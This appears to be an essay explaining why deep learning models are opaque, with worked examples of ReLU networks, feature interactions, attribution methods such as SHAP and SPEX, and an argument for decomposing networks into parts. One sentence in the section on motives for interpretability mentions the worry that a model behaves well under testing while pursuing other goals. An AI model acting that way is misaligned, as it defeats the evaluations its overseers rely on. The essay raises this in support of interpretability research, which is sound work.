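# Why Deep Learning Models Are Opaque, and the Case for Decomposing Them into Interpretable Parts

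## What it means to call a neural network a black box

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple calculations. A computer adjusts the numbers inside it until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Deep learning means using networks with many layers of these calculations. It underlies today's image recognition, many medical prediction tools and all the well-known chatbots.

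A neural network is called a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. The engineers who build the network can read every number in it, yet they usually cannot explain why a particular input leads to a particular output. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the opacity of these models to how people make them, because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

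### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a valve has two sensors, each of which reports 0 when the valve is closed and 1 when it is open. An engineer wants a network that outputs 1 when the sensors disagree and 0 when they agree. The readings, x₁ and x₂, are the inputs. Between them and the output sit two hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Here that function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. These settings do the job:

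h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The whole network consists of nine numbers: four input weights (all 1), two hidden biases (0 and −1), two output weights (1 and −2) and an output bias of 0. These numbers stay fixed, while the values of h₁ and h₂, called activations, depend on the sensor readings. The two neurons form a layer. A deep network has many layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

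| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Training finds the nine numbers automatically. It starts from arbitrary values and measures how wrong the outputs are with a loss, such as the average squared difference between each output and the right answer. Suppose training has found every number above except the output weight on h₂, which is still −1. The network then gets three cases right but outputs 1 instead of 0 when both sensors read 1, so the loss is 0.25. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 0.5, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. Lowering it to −1.5 reduces the loss to 0.0625, and further steps bring the weight closer to −2. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once in this way, and an algorithm called backpropagation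 computes the slopes.

The last column of the table shows the results of an ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see how the output changes. Without h₂, the network fails only when both sensors read 1, so h₂ is the part that cancels the double count. But the result depends on how one neutralises the neuron. If h₂ is fixed at its average over the four cases (0.25) instead of at zero, all four outputs shift.

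The formulas also reveal something the table doesn't show, which is that this network only adds the two sensor readings and never compares them. Its output rises until the sum reaches 1 and falls after that. If the valve sticks half open and both sensors report 0.5, they agree, but the network still outputs 1, a false alarm. A second network with the same layout could use h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the output h₁ + h₂. It gives the same answers in all four training cases and correctly outputs 0 for the half-open valve. Someone who sees only those four cases cannot tell the two networks apart, but someone who sees the weights can do so with a minute of algebra.

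### From nine numbers to a language model

Large language models use a design called the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. The list at each token's position is a running total, called the residual stream, to which each later part of the model adds its output. The two main kinds of parts alternate through the layers. An attention head moves information between positions by computing, for each token, a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, with a weighting that depends on the text. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") handles each position separately and works like the valve network on a larger scale, computing weighted sums, applying a nonlinear function, then computing more weighted sums. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's list into a score for every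 possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is far smaller than current ones but that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, and about 124 million weights in all.

Researchers use the word "feature" for two things. An input feature is a variable that a model receives, such as x₁, a patient's age or a word of text. A learned feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In the first valve network, h₂ is a learned feature that roughly means "both sensors read open". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. Specialists can measure cortical thickness in brain scans and give that number to a model, and anyone in the field can check it. A network that works from the raw image forms its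 own features, and it is hard to tell how it arrived at them or whether they match anything psychiatrists recognise. The valve network has one learned feature per neuron, but large networks often lack this one-to-one match.

### Why full access is not understanding

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) grants that every weight in a neural network can be inspected, even when there are billions, but points out that people generally cannot translate the resulting formula into statements about the thing the model describes. Duede contrasts this with linear regression, which predicts an outcome by adding up variables, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Because each coefficient belongs to a named variable, one can see how that variable relates to the predicted outcome.

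The philosopher Paul Humphreys borrowed an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. A trained network's weights are similarly hard to interpret. Most interpretability methods also run the model and record its activations, which helps. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

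Even a complete record of a network's computation is not enough to understand it. Creel (2020) observes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a patient person could trace an image through the thousands of neurons in a smaller network and correctly predict how the network will classify it. That person would still not know why the classification succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. The trace lacks a higher-level description, such as "it adds up the sensors and penalises a sum above 1".

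### Several things people mean by "opaque"

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Printing the valve network's formulas removed the secrecy, and defining ReLU removed the technical barrier for readers who didn't know the term. The network has only nine numbers, so scale was not a problem. Large networks remain opaque because of their scale and complexity, even after a company has published the weights and experts have studied them.

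A simple model can also be a black box if it is kept secret. US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the model secret, though its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes deep learning models as black boxes of a different kind, because they are functions too complicated for any human to comprehend.

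*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the standard philosophical definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them. Under this definition, a large language model is opaque to everyone, unlike the valve network, which is transparent to anyone who has followed the algebra.

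It is hard to decide which elements are relevant. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) discusses this problem for computer simulations. If the computation is divided into a few big steps, a scientist may well know them all, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, based on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. This seems to fit neural networks better, since anyone can check a single multiplication inside GPT-2, but doing so explains almost nothing about why the model produces a given output.

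Creel separates three kinds of transparency, and a system can have any one without the others:

- Algorithmic transparency is knowing the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. For the first valve network, the rule is the sum with its penalty.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules. Here the bias of −1 and the output weight of −2 produce the penalty.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data. The formulas are no help with this one: a sensor stuck at 1 would corrupt the output without changing a single weight.

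Creel concludes that large networks lack algorithmic transparency. Duede adds that they lack structural transparency too, since nobody can see how weights carry out an algorithm that nobody has identified. The two disagree less than they seem to, because "the algorithm" can mean two things. It can mean the arithmetic of multiplying and adding, which is plain in the code, or the procedure that training produced, which is not transparent at either level.

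Computer scientists more often use the scheme from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The valve network is both. Lipton stresses that whether a model meets these criteria depends more on its size than on its type, so a linear model with thousands of variables can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Intuitive explanations can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age or a weak immune system.

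Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method, and even the valve network lacks it. Training is proven to converge to a unique solution for linear regression, but not for the valve network. If both hidden neurons start with negative weights and negative biases, they output zero in all four cases. The ReLU is flat there, so the slope of the loss is zero for every parameter except the output bias. Training can then change only that bias, so the network never does better than outputting 0.5 in every case, with a loss of 0.25.

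The field's vocabulary is inconsistent. Creel's "algorithmic transparency" covers the learned procedure as well as the learning method, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same phrase for models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that definition would include any network with published weights.

### The training procedure and the trained model

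A trained neural network is opaque, even though people know how to make one. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the training procedure is transparent, and that students in a first machine learning course often write their own backpropagation code. But knowing the procedure isn't enough to understand the network it produces. In the valve example, gradient descent can arrive at either of the two networks, depending on the starting weights, and both reach a loss of zero. Knowing how the network was trained therefore does not reveal whether it adds the sensors or compares them.

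Knowing a network's training procedure is also not the same as understanding what happens during training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this gap learning opacity. They attribute it to the way training depends on the starting weights, the training data and feedback from one update to the next. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, since a method without those three properties would not learn the way neural networks do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability research has concentrated on describing the mechanisms in finished networks, with much less work on how and why those mechanisms form.

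### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One way to avoid a black box is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Another approach is to keep the black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin writes that "explanation" here usually means a separate model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. For example, the popular method LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions of a complicated one.

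An after-the-fact explanation can match a model's outputs yet lack faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes. In the valve example, "It raises an alarm when the sensors differ" matches the first network in every training case but is wrong about the mechanism. The same problem arose with COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a model that reproduced COMPAS scores and showed bias against Black defendants. Rudin objected that this could not establish how COMPAS itself arrived at its scores. Lipton is more forgiving of after-the-fact explanations, because a doctor may learn something from a diagnostic model that points to similar past cases, even if the comparison reveals nothing about the model's inner workings.

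Decomposing a trained network doesn't fit neatly into the division between inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations. It happens after training, but it examines the model's own weights and activations rather than a substitute model. This lets researchers test whether the resulting account is faithful, for instance by ablation, though it doesn't guarantee that it is.

### Why people want to see inside

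Trust is the reason people give most often. Creel reports that doctors distrust diagnostic tools that don't explain their results, so they don't use them, even where the tools have reduced errors. Lipton is sceptical of the word, because if trust just means confidence that a model is accurate, measuring its accuracy should be enough. Doboszewski and Elder similarly hold that astronomers imaging black holes can rely on an opaque method as long as they check its results with independent methods.

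The case is stronger where tests may miss something. Ratti describes networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information accidentally encoded in the picture. They score well until that information is missing, much as the first valve network does until the valve sticks halfway. AI safety researchers worry about a more serious version of this problem, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other goals. Barez and colleagues argue that safety training and adversarial testing, which work only on behaviour, do not reliably protect against this. They also say it is unclear whether current ways of studying a model's internals would do better.

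Scientists have a different motive, since a network that predicts well may have learned a pattern they have not noticed. Duede recounts how mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, one of its properties, from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. The mathematicians identified the three measurements its accuracy depended on most and used them to formulate a conjecture. They did not need to know how the network worked, because the conjecture would be judged by ordinary proof.

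## Why nonlinearity and feature interactions block direct reading

A linear model is readable because each of its coefficients means the same thing for every input. Suppose a model predicts a flat's monthly rent in euros as 300 + 12 × (floor area in square metres) − 40 × (distance from the centre in kilometres). One more square metre adds €12 to the prediction, whatever the flat's size or location. A reader can therefore fully understand how the model behaves by reading its coefficients one at a time.

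Neural networks also consist largely of weighted sums, and stacking these does not by itself make a model harder to read. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a hundred-layer network with no nonlinear functions would be equivalent to one linear model with a single coefficient per input. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU break this equivalence. They let an input's effect depend on its own value, as when rent climbs steeply with floor area up to 50 square metres and slowly after that. People can still read such an effect by plotting it as a curve, which is the idea behind additive models. Reading gets much harder when the effect of one input depends on the value of another, which researchers call a feature interaction.

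### A function whose inputs look useless one at a time

Suppose f = x₁·x₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Whether x₁ is +1 or −1, the output is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages zero. On average, then, x₁ has no effect on the output, and neither does x₂. The best linear model of f always predicts zero and accounts for none of the variation in the output, even though the two inputs together determine it exactly.

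The valve alarm from the previous section is the same function, shifted and rescaled. If −1 stands for closed and +1 for open, the product x₁x₂ is +1 when the sensors agree and −1 when they disagree, so the alarm is (1 − x₁x₂)/2. If all four combinations are equally likely, one sensor's reading alone gives no information about whether the alarm will sound.

Statisticians separate individual effects from interactions with the functional ANOVA decomposition (short for "analysis of variance"), which writes any function of n inputs as

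f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + terms for triples, quadruples and so on.

For independent inputs, the recipe is simple:

- f₀ is the average output.
- fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average output with xᵢ held fixed, minus f₀.
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the average output with both inputs held fixed, minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ.

Higher terms are defined the same way, by subtracting everything that smaller sets of inputs already explain. Because the terms don't overlap, their variances add up to the variance of the output. We can therefore calculate what share of a model's behaviour comes from single inputs, what share from pairs, and so on.

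For x₁·x₂, the constant and both single-input terms are zero, so the pair term accounts for all of the variance. Most interactions are less extreme. A logical AND, for example, outputs 1 if both of its 0/1 inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. Its f₀ is 1/4, and f₁, f₂ and f₁₂ each take the values +1/4 and −1/4. These three terms have equal variance, so a linear reading captures two thirds of the AND's variance, compared with none of the product's.

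The decomposition is exact for any network, but it can be far too long to read. A few pages of text contain more than 1,000 tokens, and a model with just 1,000 inputs has 1,000 single-input terms, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Across all orders, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, a number with 302 digits. The terms also depend on which inputs are likely. If the two valve sensors agreed in every case the model saw, their product would be constant and there would be no variance to divide up. When inputs are correlated, the simple recipe no longer yields separate, non-overlapping terms.

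Whether anyone can read a model this way therefore depends on how many of its terms are large enough to matter.

### A ReLU network as a patchwork of linear models

ReLU networks look more promising. For any input, each neuron is either on (passing its value along) or off (outputting zero). As long as the same neurons stay on, the network computes only weighted sums, so it is equivalent to a single linear model. The input space therefore divides into regions, with one linear formula in each.

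The first valve network has three regions. When x₁ + x₂ is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. When the sum is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is on and the output is x₁ + x₂. When it is above 1, both are on and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. The coefficient of x₁ is 0, +1 or −1, depending on the region. Each formula is as easy to read as the rent model, so the difficulty comes from the number of regions.

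In theory, the number of linear regions can be enormous. N neurons have 2ᴺ on/off patterns, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known construction that comes close to this kind of growth. It uses 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 neurons give over a million teeth. But when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the network's weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

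Hanin and Rolnick then counted the regions in networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Along a straight line through the input space, the number of regions stayed close to the number of neurons before and throughout training. On a plane through three training images, a network with 192 neurons had about 40,000 regions, roughly the square of the number of neurons. That network has 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible on/off patterns.

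Depth had surprisingly little effect on the number of regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on the average number of regions in networks with random weights, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of layers. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones.

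Trained networks are still too complex to read, even though these results make them look much simpler than the worst case. The small counts are only for lines and planes. For a network with n inputs and N neurons, the 2019 bound is roughly Nⁿ/n! when N is larger than n, which grows very fast with n. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, such as 192 neurons and 784 pixels, the bound is 2ᴺ, the theoretical maximum. Even the 40,000 linear formulas for one thin slice are too many for anyone to read.

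The regions are also small. In the MNIST networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is less than 0.01 in pixel-value units. So the coefficients at a given image are exact, but only for images almost identical to it.

Most language models don't have exactly linear regions, because they use smooth nonlinear functions instead of ReLU. They also contain feature interactions by design. An attention head multiplies information from each token by a weight, and both depend on the text, so its output contains products much like x₁·x₂.

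### Explaining one prediction at a time

Since a whole network is too complicated to read, many people settle for explaining single predictions. The two most popular methods, LIME and SHAP, score each input's contribution to one prediction.

LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts hidden, for example a sentence with some words masked, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the black box's outputs from which parts were visible, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original and favours few nonzero coefficients.

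SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation starts from the model's average output, with every input unknown, then reveals the actual inputs one by one and records how much each changes the average output. These changes depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The values always add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its average output.

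With the inputs independent and uniform as before, the average output of x₁·x₂ is 0. At the point (1, 1), revealing x₁ = 1 leaves the average at 0, because x₂ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Revealing x₂ = 1 then raises it to 1. In this order x₂ gets all the credit, and in the other order x₁ does, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The function 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has the same Shapley values at this point, because revealing each input raises the average by 0.5 in either order.

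| Function | Shapley values at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Output if x₁ flips | Output if both flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The explanations are identical, but the functions respond quite differently to a change in the inputs. When the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value is the sum of all the ANOVA terms that contain it, with each term divided equally among its inputs. The pair term of x₁·x₂ equals 1 at this point, so each input receives 0.5, and the scores don't show that both halves came from the same interaction. Explanations at other points would help distinguish the functions. At (1, −1), for instance, the values are −0.5 and −0.5 for the product but 0.5 and −0.5 for the sum.

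LIME has the same problem. If hiding an input means averaging over it, the four copies of (1, 1) give outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the product, and 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the sum. With equal weight on every copy and no preference for small coefficients, the best linear fit assigns 0.5 to each input in both cases. However, the fit accounts for only two thirds of the variation for the product, compared with all of it for the sum. Anyone using LIME should therefore check how closely the linear model fits, in addition to its coefficients.

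Feature interactions are common in real text. The running example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although each is negative in most contexts and the praise comes from their combination.

### How many interactions real models use

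Masking can also measure interactions. If each word or sentence of a prompt is randomly masked or left visible, it becomes an on/off input, and the functional ANOVA applies directly. Kang and colleagues did this for two language models. They masked words for a small model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, and sentences for Llama-3.2-3B, which answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

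For short prompts, they could fit every term up to a given order. The table gives the share of output variation (R²) that each fit reproduced on new random masks.

| Task and length | Single inputs only | With pairs | With triples | With fourth-order terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | not run |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
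| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | not run |

In sentiment analysis, the effects of single words explain most of the model's output, and interactions between pairs of words explain nearly all the rest. In question answering, however, scoring each sentence separately leaves more than half of the variation in the output unexplained, and a noticeable part remains even after including interactions among up to four sentences.

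Longer prompts have too many terms to list, so Kang and colleagues developed SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which searches for the large terms without checking each one. It chooses masking patterns that combine the contributions of many interactions into shared totals. If only a few interactions are large, most totals contain at most one of them. Shifting the masks then flips the sign of a total in a pattern that identifies the words involved. SPEX decodes this pattern using the mathematics of error-correcting codes from digital communications. It then subtracts the interactions it has found and repeats the search on what is left.

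On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.71 with about 82 terms on average, compared with 0.59 for LIME. SHAP's R² was far below zero, so its values predicted the masked outputs worse than a constant would. Kang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the original output rather than to predict masked ones.

More than 82 interactions may matter in a long review, since the 82 that SPEX kept left nearly 30% of the variation unexplained. SPEX also kept fewer terms as the reviews got longer, down from about 370 for the shortest, while its fit got worse. This probably reflects the limits of the search more than the model. Kang and colleagues report that most of the interactions they found involved fewer than five words, but their settings made much larger ones hard to detect.

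The follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), found that when a set of three words was among the top interactions, the pairs inside it usually were too, and that larger interactions in general tend to come with their smaller subsets. The method uses this pattern to get equally good fits with about a tenth as many runs of the model. Around 200 terms were enough on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The pattern may arise because an AND of four words, written as ANOVA terms, expands into 16 terms of equal magnitude, one for each subset of the words. Some of the 200 terms may therefore be fragments of a smaller number of AND-like conditions.

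Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, describe networks in terms of AND and OR interactions between parts of the input. They chose about ten parts of each input, such as ten phrases from a prompt, and computed the output for every combination of masked and visible parts. Out of roughly 2,000 possible interactions, between 10 and 79 had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. This number didn't change much with model size, for language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The top 100 interactions reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997.

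That is much stronger evidence of sparsity than the SPEX results, but for an easier problem. Zhang and colleagues selected the phrases by hand and left the rest of the prompt in place, and their fitting procedure favours solutions with few large terms. They also acknowledge that ANDs and ORs are only one way to describe what a network has learned. Sparsity also isn't guaranteed. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which it follows, including that the network doesn't rely on interactions among very large numbers of inputs.

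A single interaction can be useful even if the full list of interactions is too long to read. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing them with words such as "tram" made little difference. SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. The model had apparently responded to the wording of the famous puzzle. This is only one example, but it is persuasive because the explanation led to a correct prediction.

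A model's own components also interact. *ProxySPEX* treats the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B as on/off inputs and measures the model's accuracy on history questions. The heads contributed mostly independently in the first three layers, but interactions played a much larger role in the last three, especially among heads in the same layer. Ablating one head at a time should therefore describe the early layers more accurately than the late ones.

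So the interactions are often sparse enough for a computer to list, but less often sparse enough for a person to understand. A list of 80 to 200 terms covers one prompt, and another prompt needs a new list, though some interactions recur across inputs. In a network trained to recognise eyeglasses, Zhang and colleagues found that a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83% of the important ones in an average face, after people had marked the eyes, nose and other parts in each picture. Kang and colleagues showed that the interactions SPEX finds in HotpotQA match the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that those human labels are flat sets with no logical structure, so the match doesn't show that people can understand the interactions themselves.

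### How hard explanation is in the worst case

Better algorithms cannot fully remove these difficulties if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. In that case, for some natural questions, no fast algorithm can work for every network.

Suppose a classifier with yes/no inputs rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks for the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision. With a linear classifier, we can easily find this number by ranking the inputs by how far changing each one would move the score towards approval, then changing them in that order until the decision flips.

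In a multilayer network, it can be very hard to determine whether any change to an input would flip the output. For 0/1 inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND and 1 − x computes NOT, and a network can combine them to compute any logical formula. Suppose a network outputs 1 when its inputs make some formula true and 0 otherwise, and it outputs 0 for a given input. Some change to that input will flip the output only if the formula can be made true. Deciding whether it can is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time on some formulas.

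Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this sort of contrast into a definition. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question belongs to an easier complexity class. Linear classifiers are therefore more interpretable than multilayer networks when the question is how few input features must change to alter the output. Because the ranking depends on the question, the definition doesn't put all models on a single scale.

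Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest circuit that preserves a network's answers on a list of test inputs after ablating all the other neurons. If the network has one hidden layer and answers "yes" whenever any hidden neuron is active, then for a list of "yes" inputs, the circuit must keep at least one neuron that is active on each input. Choosing the fewest such neurons is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found that many versions of this task are intractable for multilayer networks, in some cases even when an approximate answer would do, though some more modest questions are tractable.

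Such results rule out a fast method that finds the best answer for every possible network. They don't show that trained networks are hard cases, because the proofs rely on networks built to encode logic puzzles. The count of linear regions gives reason for caution about applying worst-case results to trained networks. The worst case required finely tuned weights, and trained networks fell far short of it along the lines and planes that Hanin and Rolnick examined. SPEX likewise avoids an exponential search when a model's interactions are sparse, though Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when they aren't.

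A good answer may also be much easier to find than the best one. In the set cover example, a researcher can repeatedly pick the neuron that is active on the most inputs not yet covered. With 1,000 test inputs, this method selects at most about 7.5 times the minimum number of neurons. However, the result doesn't generally prove that the circuit is the smallest. If a search returns 40 neurons, 40 are enough for those inputs and that kind of ablation, but a smaller set might also be enough.

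## The argument for taking a model apart

The valve alarm is hard to explain one sensor at a time, but the two neurons that compute it are easy to follow. Other feature interactions that are hard to explain from a model's inputs and outputs may also have simple explanations in terms of its parts, and most attempts to decompose neural networks are based on the hope that they do.

Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with ten possible states. Someone who studies the parts one at a time has 100 states to examine, while the whole machine has 10¹⁰ joint states. At one state per second, examining the parts would take under two minutes, and examining every joint state would take more than 300 years. But studying the parts separately works only if each part behaves in much the same way whatever the other nine are doing. If its behaviour depends on the exact state of all the others, someone who has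 made the 100 observations still knows very little about the machine.

### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon used a safe to illustrate how solving a problem in parts reduces the work. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one and needs only about 500 attempts.

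If the dials clicked only when both dials in a pair were right, the burglar would need about 25,000 attempts. With two groups of five, it would take about 10 billion. The number of attempts depends mainly on how many dials the burglar has to get right at the same time.

Simon's term for systems that people can study in this piecemeal way is "nearly decomposable". The standard example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large values of rᵢⱼ form square blocks along the diagonal of the table, one block per room, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Two things follow:

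- In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each room depends on the others only in an aggregate way, here through their average temperatures.

After a few hours, one thermometer per room therefore describes the building as well as one per cubicle.

The result doesn't apply directly to a neural network computing a single answer, because that computation has no short and long run of this kind. But we can still apply its condition that strong connections lie within parts and that the weak ones between parts matter only in aggregate.

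Trained networks may not meet this condition. Simon notes that very few conceivable systems do, although many natural ones do, and offers an evolutionary explanation. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts and face a 1% chance of interruption as they add each part. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. The first finishes watches about 4,000 times faster. Evolution similarly favours systems built from stable pieces. But gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once and keeps its progress when interrupted, so this explanation gives little reason to expect separable parts in a neural network.

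### A research strategy that can fail

In *Discovering complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists take systems apart. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) summarises their account, in which decomposition means dividing a system's overall activity into tasks and localisation means finding the components that perform them. Interpretability researchers use "decomposition" more loosely, to mean dividing up the network itself.

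Scientists often begin with an account that is too simple. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas. Researchers then often discover feedback between the areas, with each modifying what the others do. Bechtel thinks the first account is useful even though it is wrong, because its failures show how to revise it.

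On this view, parts need only enough independence for someone to identify what each does. The macaque visual system has 32 regions with roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Yet some regions process colour, and others process shape or movement. Dense wiring alone therefore doesn't rule out a useful decomposition.

Researchers can also look for the wrong parts. A programmer might regulate a steam engine with separate steps that measure the speed, compare it with a target and adjust the valve. James Watt's governor instead uses spinning arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close the valve through a linkage. Each piece has a function, but none performs the comparison. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of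 clock faces. The model used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

Other philosophers think the strategy sometimes fails altogether. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains explanations that involve neither decomposition nor localisation. In a follow-up paper, they attribute such failures partly to contextuality, meaning that what a part does depends on its surroundings. Contextuality would be a serious problem in a neural network too, since a neuron that did a different job in every context would have no single role to describe.

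### The premises for neural networks

Applied to neural networks, the case for decomposition needs four premises:

1. The network has stable parts, which do the same job on many different inputs.
2. Only a few of these parts matter for any one input.
3. The parts interact simply enough that someone who understands them separately can work out what they do together.
4. Someone can describe what each part does.

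If all four hold, people can explain the network's behaviour by describing its parts and how they combine.

The main reason to believe the first premise is that networks do well on examples they have never seen. Sharkey and colleagues describe a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that networks do this by reusing the same computations across many inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which engineers can study to work out how it functions. The comparison is encouraging, but it assumes that a trained network has parts like the functions and variables a programmer puts in a program, even though nobody wrote source code for the network's behaviour.

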